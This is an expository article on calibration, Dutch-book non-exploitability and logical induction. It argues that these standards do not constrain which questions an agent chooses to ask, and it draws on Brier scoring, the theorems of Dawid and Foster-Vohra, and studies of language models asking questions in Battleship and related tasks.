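# Calibration and non-exploitability when an agent chooses its own questions

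## What does it mean for beliefs to be calibrated, or safe from exploitation by bounded traders?

Calibration and non-exploitability are two standards for judging degrees of belief. An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the statements it calls 80% likely turn out to be true, about 30% of those it calls 30% likely, and so on. It is non-exploitable if nobody can keep making money by betting against it at its own odds. Meteorologists and statisticians developed much of the theory of calibration, and philosophers of probability developed much of the theory of betting odds. Since 2016, researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of rational agents, often with AI in mind) have had a betting standard suited to reasoners with limited computing power. Both standards apply to an agent's answers, but an agent that works on its own, such as a mathematician or a computer program, also chooses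 its questions.

### Ten forecasts and a score

An agent's *credence* in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. The question of whether the statement is true is *settled* once the answer is known, and anyone can then check the credence against the answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives credences for ten statements. Five of them get 80%, and four of those five turn out true. The other five get 40%, and two of those turn out true. At both levels the stated credence equals the share of true statements, so the forecaster is calibrated on these ten. (An exact match on so few statements would be partly luck. Calibration is a property of long records, hence the "about" in the definition.)

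The usual overall grade for such a record is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between credence and outcome across all the statements, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Credence | Outcome | How many | Squared error each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | true | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | false | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | true | 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
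| 0.4 | false | 3 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The errors add up to 2.00, so the score is 0.20. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and right every time scores 0.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by adjusting their forecasts to suit the formula their superiors used to grade them. Squared error gives forecasters no incentive to do this. If a forecaster believes rain has probability p but announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

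Brier's own illustration also had ten forecasts, which were real forecasts of rain or no rain. They scored 0.19 on a scale that runs to 2 because Brier added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain". The modern form doesn't add the two, so the same forecasts would score about 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale. A series of 85 forecasts in the same article was badly calibrated, because it rained about half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

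### Calibrated and ignorant

A calibrated forecaster may know very little. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even one. One forecaster has spotted the pattern and gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, since it rains on half the days when the second forecaster says 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25 (lower is better).

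The gap has a simple source. Sort the days into bins, one for each credence the forecaster used. The *calibration score* K is the average squared gap between the credence on a bin and the share of rainy days inside it. The *refinement score* R is the average squared gap between each day's outcome and the share in its bin, which is to say how mixed the bins are. The Brier score B is the sum of the two:

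B = K + R

In the ten-forecast example, K is 0, so the Brier score of 0.20 is all refinement (R). If the forecaster had said 100% instead of 80%, the bins would have held the same statements, so R would have stayed at 0.20, but K would have risen to 0.02 and the Brier score to 0.22. A forecaster can also have perfect refinement but poor calibration. In the alternating climate, a forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones separates the days perfectly, so R is 0, but each forecast is off by 25 percentage points, so K is 1/16.

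Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor is calibrated if it ignores every observation and always reports the overall frequency of an event, so the result doesn't depend on the odd weather.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without expertise. As Foster and Hart recount, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, using a randomized procedure that involves no meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score. A procedure like that cannot in general drive the Brier score to zero, since a low refinement score takes some ability to tell days apart. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a procedure calibrated under the squared score is also calibrated under every other proper score with bounded losses.

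Calibration is still useful, mainly to people who act on forecasts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for anyone who takes a calibrated forecast at face value and picks the action that looks best. Their average loss will match what the forecasts implied, and no other rule for turning those same forecasts into actions would have done better on average. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella in the alternating climate can rely on the 50% forecaster in this limited sense, but will still either get wet or carry the umbrella unnecessarily on half the days.

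### The Dutch book

Calibration depends on how an agent's credences compare with outcomes. Betting can expose inconsistencies among the credences themselves, even before anyone learns the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. An agent has credence 0.51 in a statement S and also 0.51 in its negation, so it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Only one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1 whether or not S is true.

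A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's stated odds but together guaranteeing it a loss, is called a *Dutch book*. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability: they lie between 0 and 1, logical truths get 1, and the credences of two statements that cannot both be true add up to the credence that one or the other is true. If an agent's credences break any of these laws, a bookie can construct a Dutch book against it. If they obey the laws, no bookie can, with suitable restrictions on the bets. Agents can refuse to bet, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still argue over what the threat of a loss proves. Ramsey and de Finetti themselves thought that credences that break the laws are inconsistent in some sense.

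The law about logical truths causes the trouble. In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage asked about a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. As *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1988) presents the problem, the person would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same difficulty with the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement entails it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as any statement that entails it. The agent must therefore be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means giving φ a probability of 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation requires a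 probability of 0. An agent that has not computed the digit cannot tell which of the two values to assign.

A sensible person who hasn't computed a digit assigns a 10% probability to its being a 7. A bookie who has looked up the digit can make a Dutch book against that person using a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is, the bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and collects the dollar. If it isn't, the bookie sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. Someone who wildly guesses a probability of 0 or 1 may lose nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general observation that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not.

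The difficulty goes beyond the amount of computation required. Hacking points out that the theory covers every logical consequence of an agent's beliefs, even when nobody has a method for finding out whether a conclusion follows. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*. An agent can reduce it by thinking alone, unlike uncertainty about a hidden coin. Agents with finite time always have some logical uncertainty, so they cannot meet the standard set by the Dutch book argument.

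### A bookie with limited powers

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept the bookie but made it much weaker. Their bettors have limited computing time, and a reasoner fails only if a bettor's profit can grow without limit while the bettor's possible losses stay bounded.

The first is a market in shares of sentences from some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, written Pₙ(φ), and will buy or sell at that price. These prices are its credences, so a price of 75 cents is a credence of 75%. Some computer program must be able to generate the whole sequence of price lists.

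While the reasoner sets prices, a *deductive process* supplies proved sentences. It is a sequence of finite lists, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before, and like the prices it is computable. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner's job is to price sentences accurately well before they are proved or disproved there.

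Most sentences on any given day have neither a proof nor a refutation in the database, but their shares still need a value. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in the language. It remains plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". This filter is deliberately weak. A world in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false can stay plausible until the theorem enters the database, because detecting deeper contradictions takes work that a limited reasoner has not yet done. As the database grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

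A *trader* is a strategy that produces, for each day, an order to buy and sell shares, depending on the prices up to and including that day. The time it takes to compute the order for day n may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The size of the order must also vary continuously with the prices, because the construction would fail otherwise. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more, leaving the reasoner with no price at which supply meets demand. If the order varies continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which the trader does neither, and the reasoner can post that price.

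### One trade, and the definition of exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, φ and ψ, neither of which has a proof. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. On that day, all four combinations of truth values are plausible.

| φ | ψ | Shares pay | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
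| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

Later, the sentence "φ or ψ" enters the database. No plausible world now makes both false, so the last row disappears and the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ has been settled and perhaps neither ever will be. The reasoner's mistake was to price the two at a combined 50 cents when at least one of them had to be true.

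This single trade is not yet exploitation, because the most the trader could gain from it is $15. For the exact definition, let Tᵢ be what the trader buys and sells on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything it holds after day n. Collect these values for all days and all worlds plausible at the time:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

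The trader *exploits* the market if this set of numbers is bounded below but not above. This means its losses never exceed some fixed sum in any plausible world, but its gains can exceed any fixed sum.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem enters the database on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and in the worst plausible world it loses all of that money. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and rises by 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $49.50 while its gains grow without limit. If it had bought shares in a sentence that is never proved or refuted, its possible gains would also grow without limit, but so would its possible losses, and it would not exploit the market.

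A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A reasoner whose prices satisfy the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Any single trader has prices at which it makes no trades, roughly because its strategy treats those prices as correct. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which that combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

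If a logical inductor assigns 10% to "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", a bookie who happens to know the digit can still make 90 cents on a share if it is a 7, or 10 cents if it isn't. The criterion permits this because it is one small win. To win without limit, a trader would need a fast method for predicting digit after digit. If no such method exists, 10 cents is a safe price for "the nth digit is a 7" when n is large. A price that stayed at 30 cents would not be safe, because a trader could sell a few shares at a time, wait for the database to settle them, and make an average of about 20 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues also derive several forms of calibration from this criterion.

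In exchange for this generality, the guarantees concern only the long run. Foolish prices on any finite number of days cost only a finite amount, so the criterion does not rule them out, and the known bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. The algorithm's inventors describe it as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and usually assumes that the true one is on it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* calls this assumption "realizability". But *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a reasoner smaller than the world it lives in cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about that world. The logical induction criterion is for judging such a reasoner, because it depends on what bounded traders could win from the reasoner's prices, not on whether the reasoner ever had a true model.

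### Answering and choosing

An agent chooses which question to spend time on, then answers it by assigning a credence, which can be scored with a Brier score or posted as a price. The rule it uses to choose questions is its *query policy*. Brier's forecasters did not need one, because their job was to say whether it would rain in the next six hours. A mathematician who can spend the day on either the digits of pi or the twin prime conjecture does need one, and her credences, however good, do not determine which she will work on.

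## Why do these standards place no limit on which questions get asked?

Neither the definition of calibration nor the logical induction criterion mentions a query policy. Two agents can therefore ask completely different questions and still get the same verdict, as long as they take their credences from the same source. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an agent is calibrated on a given list of questions depends only on its credences in the answers and on which answers are true.
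2. Whether a trader can exploit an agent depends only on the agent's prices and on the deductive process that values the trader's shares.
3. Two agents that consult the same forecaster have the same credences, and so the same prices.

So on any given list of questions, either both agents are calibrated or neither is, and a trader that can exploit one can exploit the other, regardless of which questions each agent chose to ask.

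The argument requires that both agents are graded on the same list of questions. If each is graded only on the questions it asked, a forecaster that is good at one subject and bad at another could pass on one agent's list and fail on the other's. The argument also assumes that asking a question doesn't change the forecaster, which may not hold for an agent that controls which answers get checked. But both conditions are easy to meet if the forecaster is a logical inductor with a fixed deductive process, because its prices don't depend on who consults it and it is calibrated on a very wide range of lists.

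Garrabrant and colleagues proved the second point. Their theorem covers any sequence of statements, one per day, that a polynomial-time program can write out and that the axioms either prove or disprove. If infinitely many of these statements are priced at about 80% on their day, and the share of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. If the share doesn't approach a limit, it still keeps returning to about 80%. Since the theorem holds for every such sequence, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

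### One agent asks about a bridge

Suppose two agents consult the same logical inductor once a day. On day n, the first asks whether a computer simulation of a planned bridge will report a failure under load case n. The second asks whether n + 0 = n.

The first agent's questions are about the output of a program that always finishes, so arithmetic can settle them all. (Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an inductor could also take in physical evidence, such as the bits in a webcam image.) Suppose that 5% of the load cases lead to a failure, and that no efficient strategy can predict which ones are more likely to. A logical inductor's prices for such a sequence approach the true frequency, so the first agent's credences approach 5%. The second agent's questions are all theorems that a fast program can write down. For any such sequence, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches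 1 as n grows.

Both agents are therefore calibrated in the long run, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices they share. The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish them, but it ranks them in the wrong order. The first agent's score approaches 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the second agent's approaches 0, so the agent that studies n + 0 = n scores better than the one that might prevent a collapse.

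### What the inventors of logical induction concede

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their introduction, where they list among the algorithm's drawbacks that it does not "think about what to think about".

They also collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. Calibration is the fifth, and approximate safety from Dutch books is the twelfth. The fifteenth, "decision rationality", goes back at least to Savage. A reasoner with this property can concentrate on the claims that bear on a decision, and it spends only as much computation as it needs to make the right decision clear. Their algorithm has the first twelve properties and lacks the fifteenth. (It also lacks the fourteenth, which is efficiency.)

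Neither calibration nor safety from exploitation implies a sensible choice of questions. The logical induction algorithm has both properties without choosing its questions sensibly.

In their closing discussion, Garrabrant and colleagues consider Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone curious about the conjecture might want a logical inductor to devote its computing power to sentences that would imply or refute it, but the algorithm has no obvious mechanism for this. They suggest, as pure speculation, that a separate program could direct the computation. It would use a partly trained inductor to estimate which mathematical facts are likely to be related, and would occasionally train the inductor further. In such a system, the directing program would set the query policy, and the logical induction criterion would still apply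 only to the inductor.

### Every sentence has a price

One might object that a logical inductor leaves out no questions. By definition, it assigns a price to every sentence in its language, including every sentence about the bridge.

However, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed works out only finitely many prices each day. They compare it to a person filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where all but finitely many cells in each column hold a default value of 0. For nearly every sentence, then, both the sentence and its negation have a price of 0 on a given day, although one of the two must be true. A default 0 is therefore better read as a missing price than as a judgment that the sentence is false.

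The empty cells have to fill up eventually, because otherwise a trader could buy theorems for nothing. Which patterns the algorithm picks up first depends partly on the order of its list of all polynomial-time traders. It admits the kth trader on day k, and each trader starts with half the weight of the one before. A trader that specializes in load cases could be first or billionth. The proof works for any computable list that contains every polynomial-time trader at least once, so both versions of the algorithm are logical inductors. The order of the list is the nearest thing the algorithm has to a query policy, and the criterion doesn't restrict it.

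Nor can anyone compute how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 1%, and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. That program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence has a proof, by running two searches side by side:

- Search for a proof of the sentence.
- Search for a margin, and a day later than the one computed for it, on which the price is still not within that margin of 1.

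If the sentence has a proof, the first search will find it. If it has none, a logical inductor's price for it approaches a limit below 1, so the second search will succeed. One of the two searches therefore always ends and gives the right answer. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute the waiting time.

An engineer who has to approve the bridge on day 400 therefore cannot tell from the theorems whether that day's prices are any good. Even good prices help only an agent that looks them up. The second agent in the example could learn the inductor's price for any load case with one query, but it uses every query on n + 0 = n.

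### Traders profit from wrong prices

Another objection is that the criterion does seem to penalize neglect, because if a reasoner neglects a pattern, some trader will find it and make money.

Logical induction does place a requirement on what a forecaster covers, though it sets no deadline for meeting it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Each case can be proved by running the program, but the runs take longer and longer. If a reasoner kept the price of each case low until its run finished, a trader could buy shares early and collect later. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price the nth case near 1 by day n, which may be long before the run ends. The same holds for every sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate.

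But traders profit only from wrong prices. If a share in "the bridge fails under load case n" costs 5 cents and the bridge fails under 5% of the load cases, a trader that buys one share for every load case breaks even. This is true even if no agent ever looked at the price, or if an agent could have had the answer by waiting a week for the simulation to finish.

The stakes don't enter the calculation either. A share in "the bridge fails under load case 12" pays a dollar if the sentence is true, just as a share in "12 + 0 = 12" does. Traders don't need information about what a sentence means. One of them could profit from a price difference between φ and "not not φ" whatever φ means. The algorithm doesn't have that information either, since all it receives from the deductive process amounts to messages such as "sentence 8517 is false". Extending the test from beliefs to choices does not automatically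 help, because a ban on overestimating the rewards of one's choices does not by itself constrain what one chooses.

### Battleship with questions

The gap in the definitions would hardly matter in practice if every agent that answered questions well also asked good ones.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately using a version of the board game Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. One player, the Captain, has up to 40 shots to find them and may also ask up to 15 questions. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people in pairs. To test how well language models answer questions, they gave 15 models 931 questions from these games, each with an agreed correct answer. Three of the models also played as Captain.

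To grade a Captain's question, the researchers translated it into a short program and ran the program on a sample of the boards that were still possible. This gives the probability p, on the Captain's evidence so far, that the true answer is yes. They assumed that the Spotter makes a mistake 10% of the time. The expected information gain, in bits, is then

H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

where H(x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x. H is 1 bit at x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. The best possible question is as likely to get a yes as a no, and it gains 0.531 bits. A question with a one-in-eight chance of a yes gains about 0.25 bits. If the Captain could already have worked out the answer, the question gains nothing and is useless.

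| Player | Correct answers | Correct answers with reasoning and code | Bits per question | Useless questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 92.5% | – | 0.351 | 2.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 62.2% | 78.4% | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 88.8% | 0.296 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% | 0.470 | 0.2% |

GPT-5 and the human players answered questions about equally well, but GPT-5's questions gained a third more information. When GPT-4o could reason step by step and write code, it answered nearly as accurately as people did, but as Captain it asked useless questions five times as often as they did. However, the three models rank in the same order in every column, so answering and asking are not independent skills.

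The comparison between Captains is more telling. All the model Captains had GPT-5 as their Spotter, so the experiment closely matches the case of the two agents with one forecaster. No test of GPT-5's answers would have revealed that nearly a fifth of Llama-4-Scout's questions were useless. Grand and colleagues then changed only the query policy. Llama-4-Scout proposed several candidate questions each turn, and a separate calculation picked the one with the highest expected gain. Its average expected gain rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, level with GPT-5, and the share of useless questions fell to 0.2%.

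Better questions improved Llama-4-Scout's play in Battleship only slightly, raising its targeting score from 0.367 to 0.393. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the player finds ships with fewer wasted shots. When a calculation picked the shots and the model kept its own questions, the score was 0.685, and with both changes it was 0.741. Llama-4-Scout was evidently poor at using the answers, which is a separate skill from asking good questions. Questions also matter less in Battleship because the shots themselves reveal information. They mattered more in a version of Guess Who?, where the player has eight questions and a single guess to identify one of 100 characters. Better questions alone raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate in that game from 30% to 45%, and combining them with better use of the answers raised it to 72%.

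This experiment is limited as evidence about calibration because it measured only accuracy. The Spotters answered yes or no and gave no credences. The models are also old. Grand and colleagues released the first version of the study in October 2025, and all three Captains date from 2024 or 2025.

### Good odds and bad decisions about when to look

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) came closer to testing calibration itself in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. They studied when Qwen3-8B, a small open language model from 2025, stops gathering information and commits to an answer.

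In the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can name a box, which ends the game, or look inside one first. Each look multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor. If the boxes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the factor is 0.2, the model should name the first box at once, for an expected reward of 0.6, because a single look would cap the reward at 0.2. With a factor of 0.9, it should look in the first box and, if that is empty, in the second, for an expected reward of about 0.86.

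On 100 such problems, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of cases when it did not know the probabilities and in 94% when Ding and colleagues supplied them. The first figure isn't surprising, since the best strategy depends on the probabilities. In a better test of the argument, the researchers supplied the same probabilities but switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and it followed the best strategy in only 20% of cases. The model had the correct probabilities both with and without this reasoning, but it made very different choices about when to look.

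The second task used 1,000 factual questions on obscure subjects. The model could answer from memory or accept a penalty to retrieve a document first. The average gap between its stated confidence that it could answer unaided and its actual success was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical correction cut the gap to 0.029. Giving the model the corrected figures improved its retrieval decisions, which followed the penalties and probabilities more closely, but its average reward rose only about 4%, from 0.283 to 0.293. Retrieving every time earned 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226.

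The third task was to read data from a file whose exact format was hidden, though the file's name gave a hint. The model could run a test that revealed one detail of the format, or it could run its code and see whether it worked. Ding and colleagues trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and applied a penalty for each test or code run. This copy got 99.7% of its final answers right, but it always ran at least one test before running any code, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. A second copy, trained in the same way but also given estimated probabilities for each format, adapted its choices to the penalties and earned a slightly higher reward (0.268 against 0.259), although slightly fewer of its answers were right.

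### Results from later in 2026

Newer work supports the separation in part. *CruxBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark that grades only the questions. A model receives a forecasting question about a future event and proposes smaller questions that would help answer it. The grade depends on how far the answers to the smaller questions shift beliefs about the original one. Across eight models and 293 forecasting questions, even the frontier models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. But the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with independent measures of the models' general capability. Eight models is a small sample, but a correlation that high is evidence against treating question-asking as a separate skill, since whatever makes models more capable in general seems to improve their questions too.

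*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests the opposite. It grades models' final answers separately from the questions they asked to reach them. In one setting, the larger of two Qwen3 models got the right final answer more often than the smaller one (56% against 50%), but its questions scored lower for coverage (78% against 92%).

Training results also suggest a difference between the skills of asking questions and making predictions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) describes an attempt to teach language models to copy the questions of an ideal Bayesian agent, which always asks the question it expects to be most informative. The training did not carry over to held-out tasks. Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained models to copy a Bayesian model's predictions, and that training did carry over to new domains. The two projects used different tasks, so the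 contrast is only suggestive.

An agent can also be calibrated about how much it has missed. *SeekerGym* (2026) uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research to test how completely an agent gathers the information on a topic and, separately, how well it estimates that completeness. The models' raw estimates were imperfect, but a statistical correction turned them into reliable ranges, which can help an agent decide when to stop searching. An agent that correctly estimates its coverage at 40% has still missed 60% of the material.

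## Does a calibrated agent stay calibrated when it picks the questions and decides which answers get checked?

Picking questions does not by itself spoil calibration. If a calibrated agent chooses questions using only information it has already used to set its credences, about 80% of the statements it chooses and calls 80% likely will still be true. Deciding which answers get checked is riskier, because unchecked claims are left out of the agent's calibration record and bettors can't collect on them.

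### What the choice may depend on

Suppose an agent's credence in a statement equals the share of true statements among all cases where it has the same information. If the agent uses only that information to choose which statements to ask about, perhaps with a coin toss added, the fact that it asked about a statement is no further evidence of whether the statement is true. Among the statements it asks about at credence p, the share of true ones is therefore still about p.

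The argument fails if the choice depends on anything outside I. Suppose an agent assigns 50% credence to each of 1,000 statements, of which 500 are true. The program that picks its questions also receives a signal about whether each statement is true. The signal is right 80% of the time, but the agent sets its credences without using it. The signal marks 400 of the true statements and 100 of the false ones as true. If the program asks only about the statements marked as true, 80% of them are true, although the agent gave each one 50% credence.

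The credences were calibrated on the full list but were off by 30 percentage points on the selected part. If the agent had used the signal to set its credences, it would have given 80% to the favoured statements and 20% to the others, and its credences would have stayed calibrated under the same selection.

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let A be 1 if the agent asks about a statement and 0 if it doesn't. If the credences are right on average over the full list, the average of Y − P among the questions asked is

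Cov(A, Y − P) / Pr(A = 1)

In the example, the covariance is 0.15 and the agent asks half the questions, so dividing 0.15 by 0.5 gives 0.30. The choice of questions distorts the record only to the extent that it correlates with the agent's errors.

The credence itself is always a safe basis for choosing. As Gopalan and colleagues explain, a perfectly calibrated predictor has an average error of zero under every bounded weighting that depends on the prediction alone. An agent can therefore ask only about the statements it is surest of, or only about those near 50%. (The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to disappoint, is also selection by the estimate itself, and it arises when the estimates don't already allow for their own noise.)

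Calibration alone does not protect against other kinds of selection. In Foster and Hart's alternating climate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but anyone who knows the date can pick out the days when it always rains.

### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved a version of the rule for selections that use past outcomes. Each day, a forecaster gives a probability for an event, and everyone learns the outcome before the next forecast is due. The forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, who has a single probability distribution over everything that might happen and makes each forecast by updating it on all that is known so far.

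Someone now picks a test set of days. The decision to include a day may use anything known the day before, including the forecast and every earlier outcome. Dawid calls such a selection *admissible*. Among the selected days up to day k, let πₖ be the average forecast and pₖ the share of days on which the event happened. If the selection goes on forever, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability one, according to the forecaster's own distribution. The selection may not depend on the outcome it is about to test. Otherwise someone could select only dry days and force pₖ to be 0.

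Dawid also allowed the forecaster to choose the event. Each day, for example, the forecaster might name a temperature range that has a 75% chance of containing the next day's maximum in Denver. The theorem still applies because the forecaster fixes each question in advance and the answer arrives on time. A query policy therefore doesn't threaten calibration in this setting.

However, the probability of one is the forecaster's own. The theorem shows that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, but the forecasts may still turn out to be miscalibrated. Dawid considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Even if 80% of the temperatures came out above the forecaster's stated medians for years, a coherent forecaster would have to stay certain that the forecasts would prove calibrated in the long run, and could not use the record to correct them.

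If the forecaster's model of the world is correct, real calibration follows, but if the model is wrong, a well-chosen test set can reveal the error. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecaster assumes that it rains each day with the same unknown chance, independently of other days. After r rainy days out of n, it gives a chance of rain of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose each day's weather in fact repeats the previous day's 80% of the time. Half of all days are rainy in the long run, so the forecasts settle near 50% and look calibrated. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day, so testing only those days would reveal that the forecaster neglected the previous day's weather.

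The theorem also assumes that the forecaster gets answers promptly. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who learns every outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster facing a set of interchangeable questions expects to be calibrated only if the questions seem independent.

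Suppose a forecaster thinks a quiz is equally likely to have 90% true statements or 10%. The forecaster's credence in each statement is then 50%. If no answers are revealed, it stays at 50% throughout, even though the forecaster knows in advance that the share of true statements will be far from 50%. If the forecaster learns the answer after each question, the credence soon moves close to 90% or 10%.

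### An opponent who picks the outcomes

Dawid's guarantee depends on the forecaster's beliefs. Oakes (1985) showed that no fixed forecasting rule can have the more useful guarantee of being calibrated whatever happens. The rule's next forecast can be worked out in advance, so the real chance of rain could differ from it every time. For example, it could rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise.

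Foster and Vohra's 1998 procedure, which needs no knowledge of the weather, avoids this by drawing each forecast at random. An opponent may know the procedure and the whole history but must choose the outcome without seeing the current draw. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes how fast such procedures work in terms of the total calibration error after T forecasts. For each credence the forecaster used, there is a gap between the number of events that happened and the number the credence implied, and the total error is the sum of these gaps. Foster and Vohra's bound on the expected error grows like T^(2/3).

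A proof by Sergiu Hart shows where the exponent comes from. It starts with a forecaster who can see the chance of rain that the opponent has set for the day. Over a million forecasts, this forecaster rounds each day's chance to the nearest of 100 values: 0.5%, 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5%.

- Rounding costs at most 0.005 per forecast, or 5,000 in total.
- Luck adds at most about 5,000 more. A value used n times misses by about ½√n on average at worst, and the sum over 100 values is largest when each is used 10,000 times.

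For a million forecasts, the total is at most about 10,000 (a million to the power 2/3), or one percentage point per forecast. This bound unrealistically assumes that the forecaster can see its opponent's strategy. But because the bound holds for any strategy the opponent might use, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some randomized forecasting strategy does equally well against every opponent without seeing the opponent's strategy.

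The exponent of 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades. According to Dai and Fishelson, Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025, and in 2026 Zhang found a polynomial-time forecaster with an exponent below 2/3. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit improvement in October 2026, an exponent of 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound for a million forecasts from 10,000 to about 9,500.

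The guarantee holds however the opponent chooses the outcomes, so it also covers an agent that picks its own questions. Each answer must arrive before the next forecast, and the choice of question must not depend on the current random draw. The guarantee applies to the record as a whole, so an outsider with extra information can still find a subset on which the forecasts look poorly calibrated.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studied an idealized predictor that is calibrated on every possible sequence without randomizing its forecasts in this way. It is a variant of Solomonoff induction, which combines a vast range of hypotheses about the data and gives simpler ones more weight. The predictor also has a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

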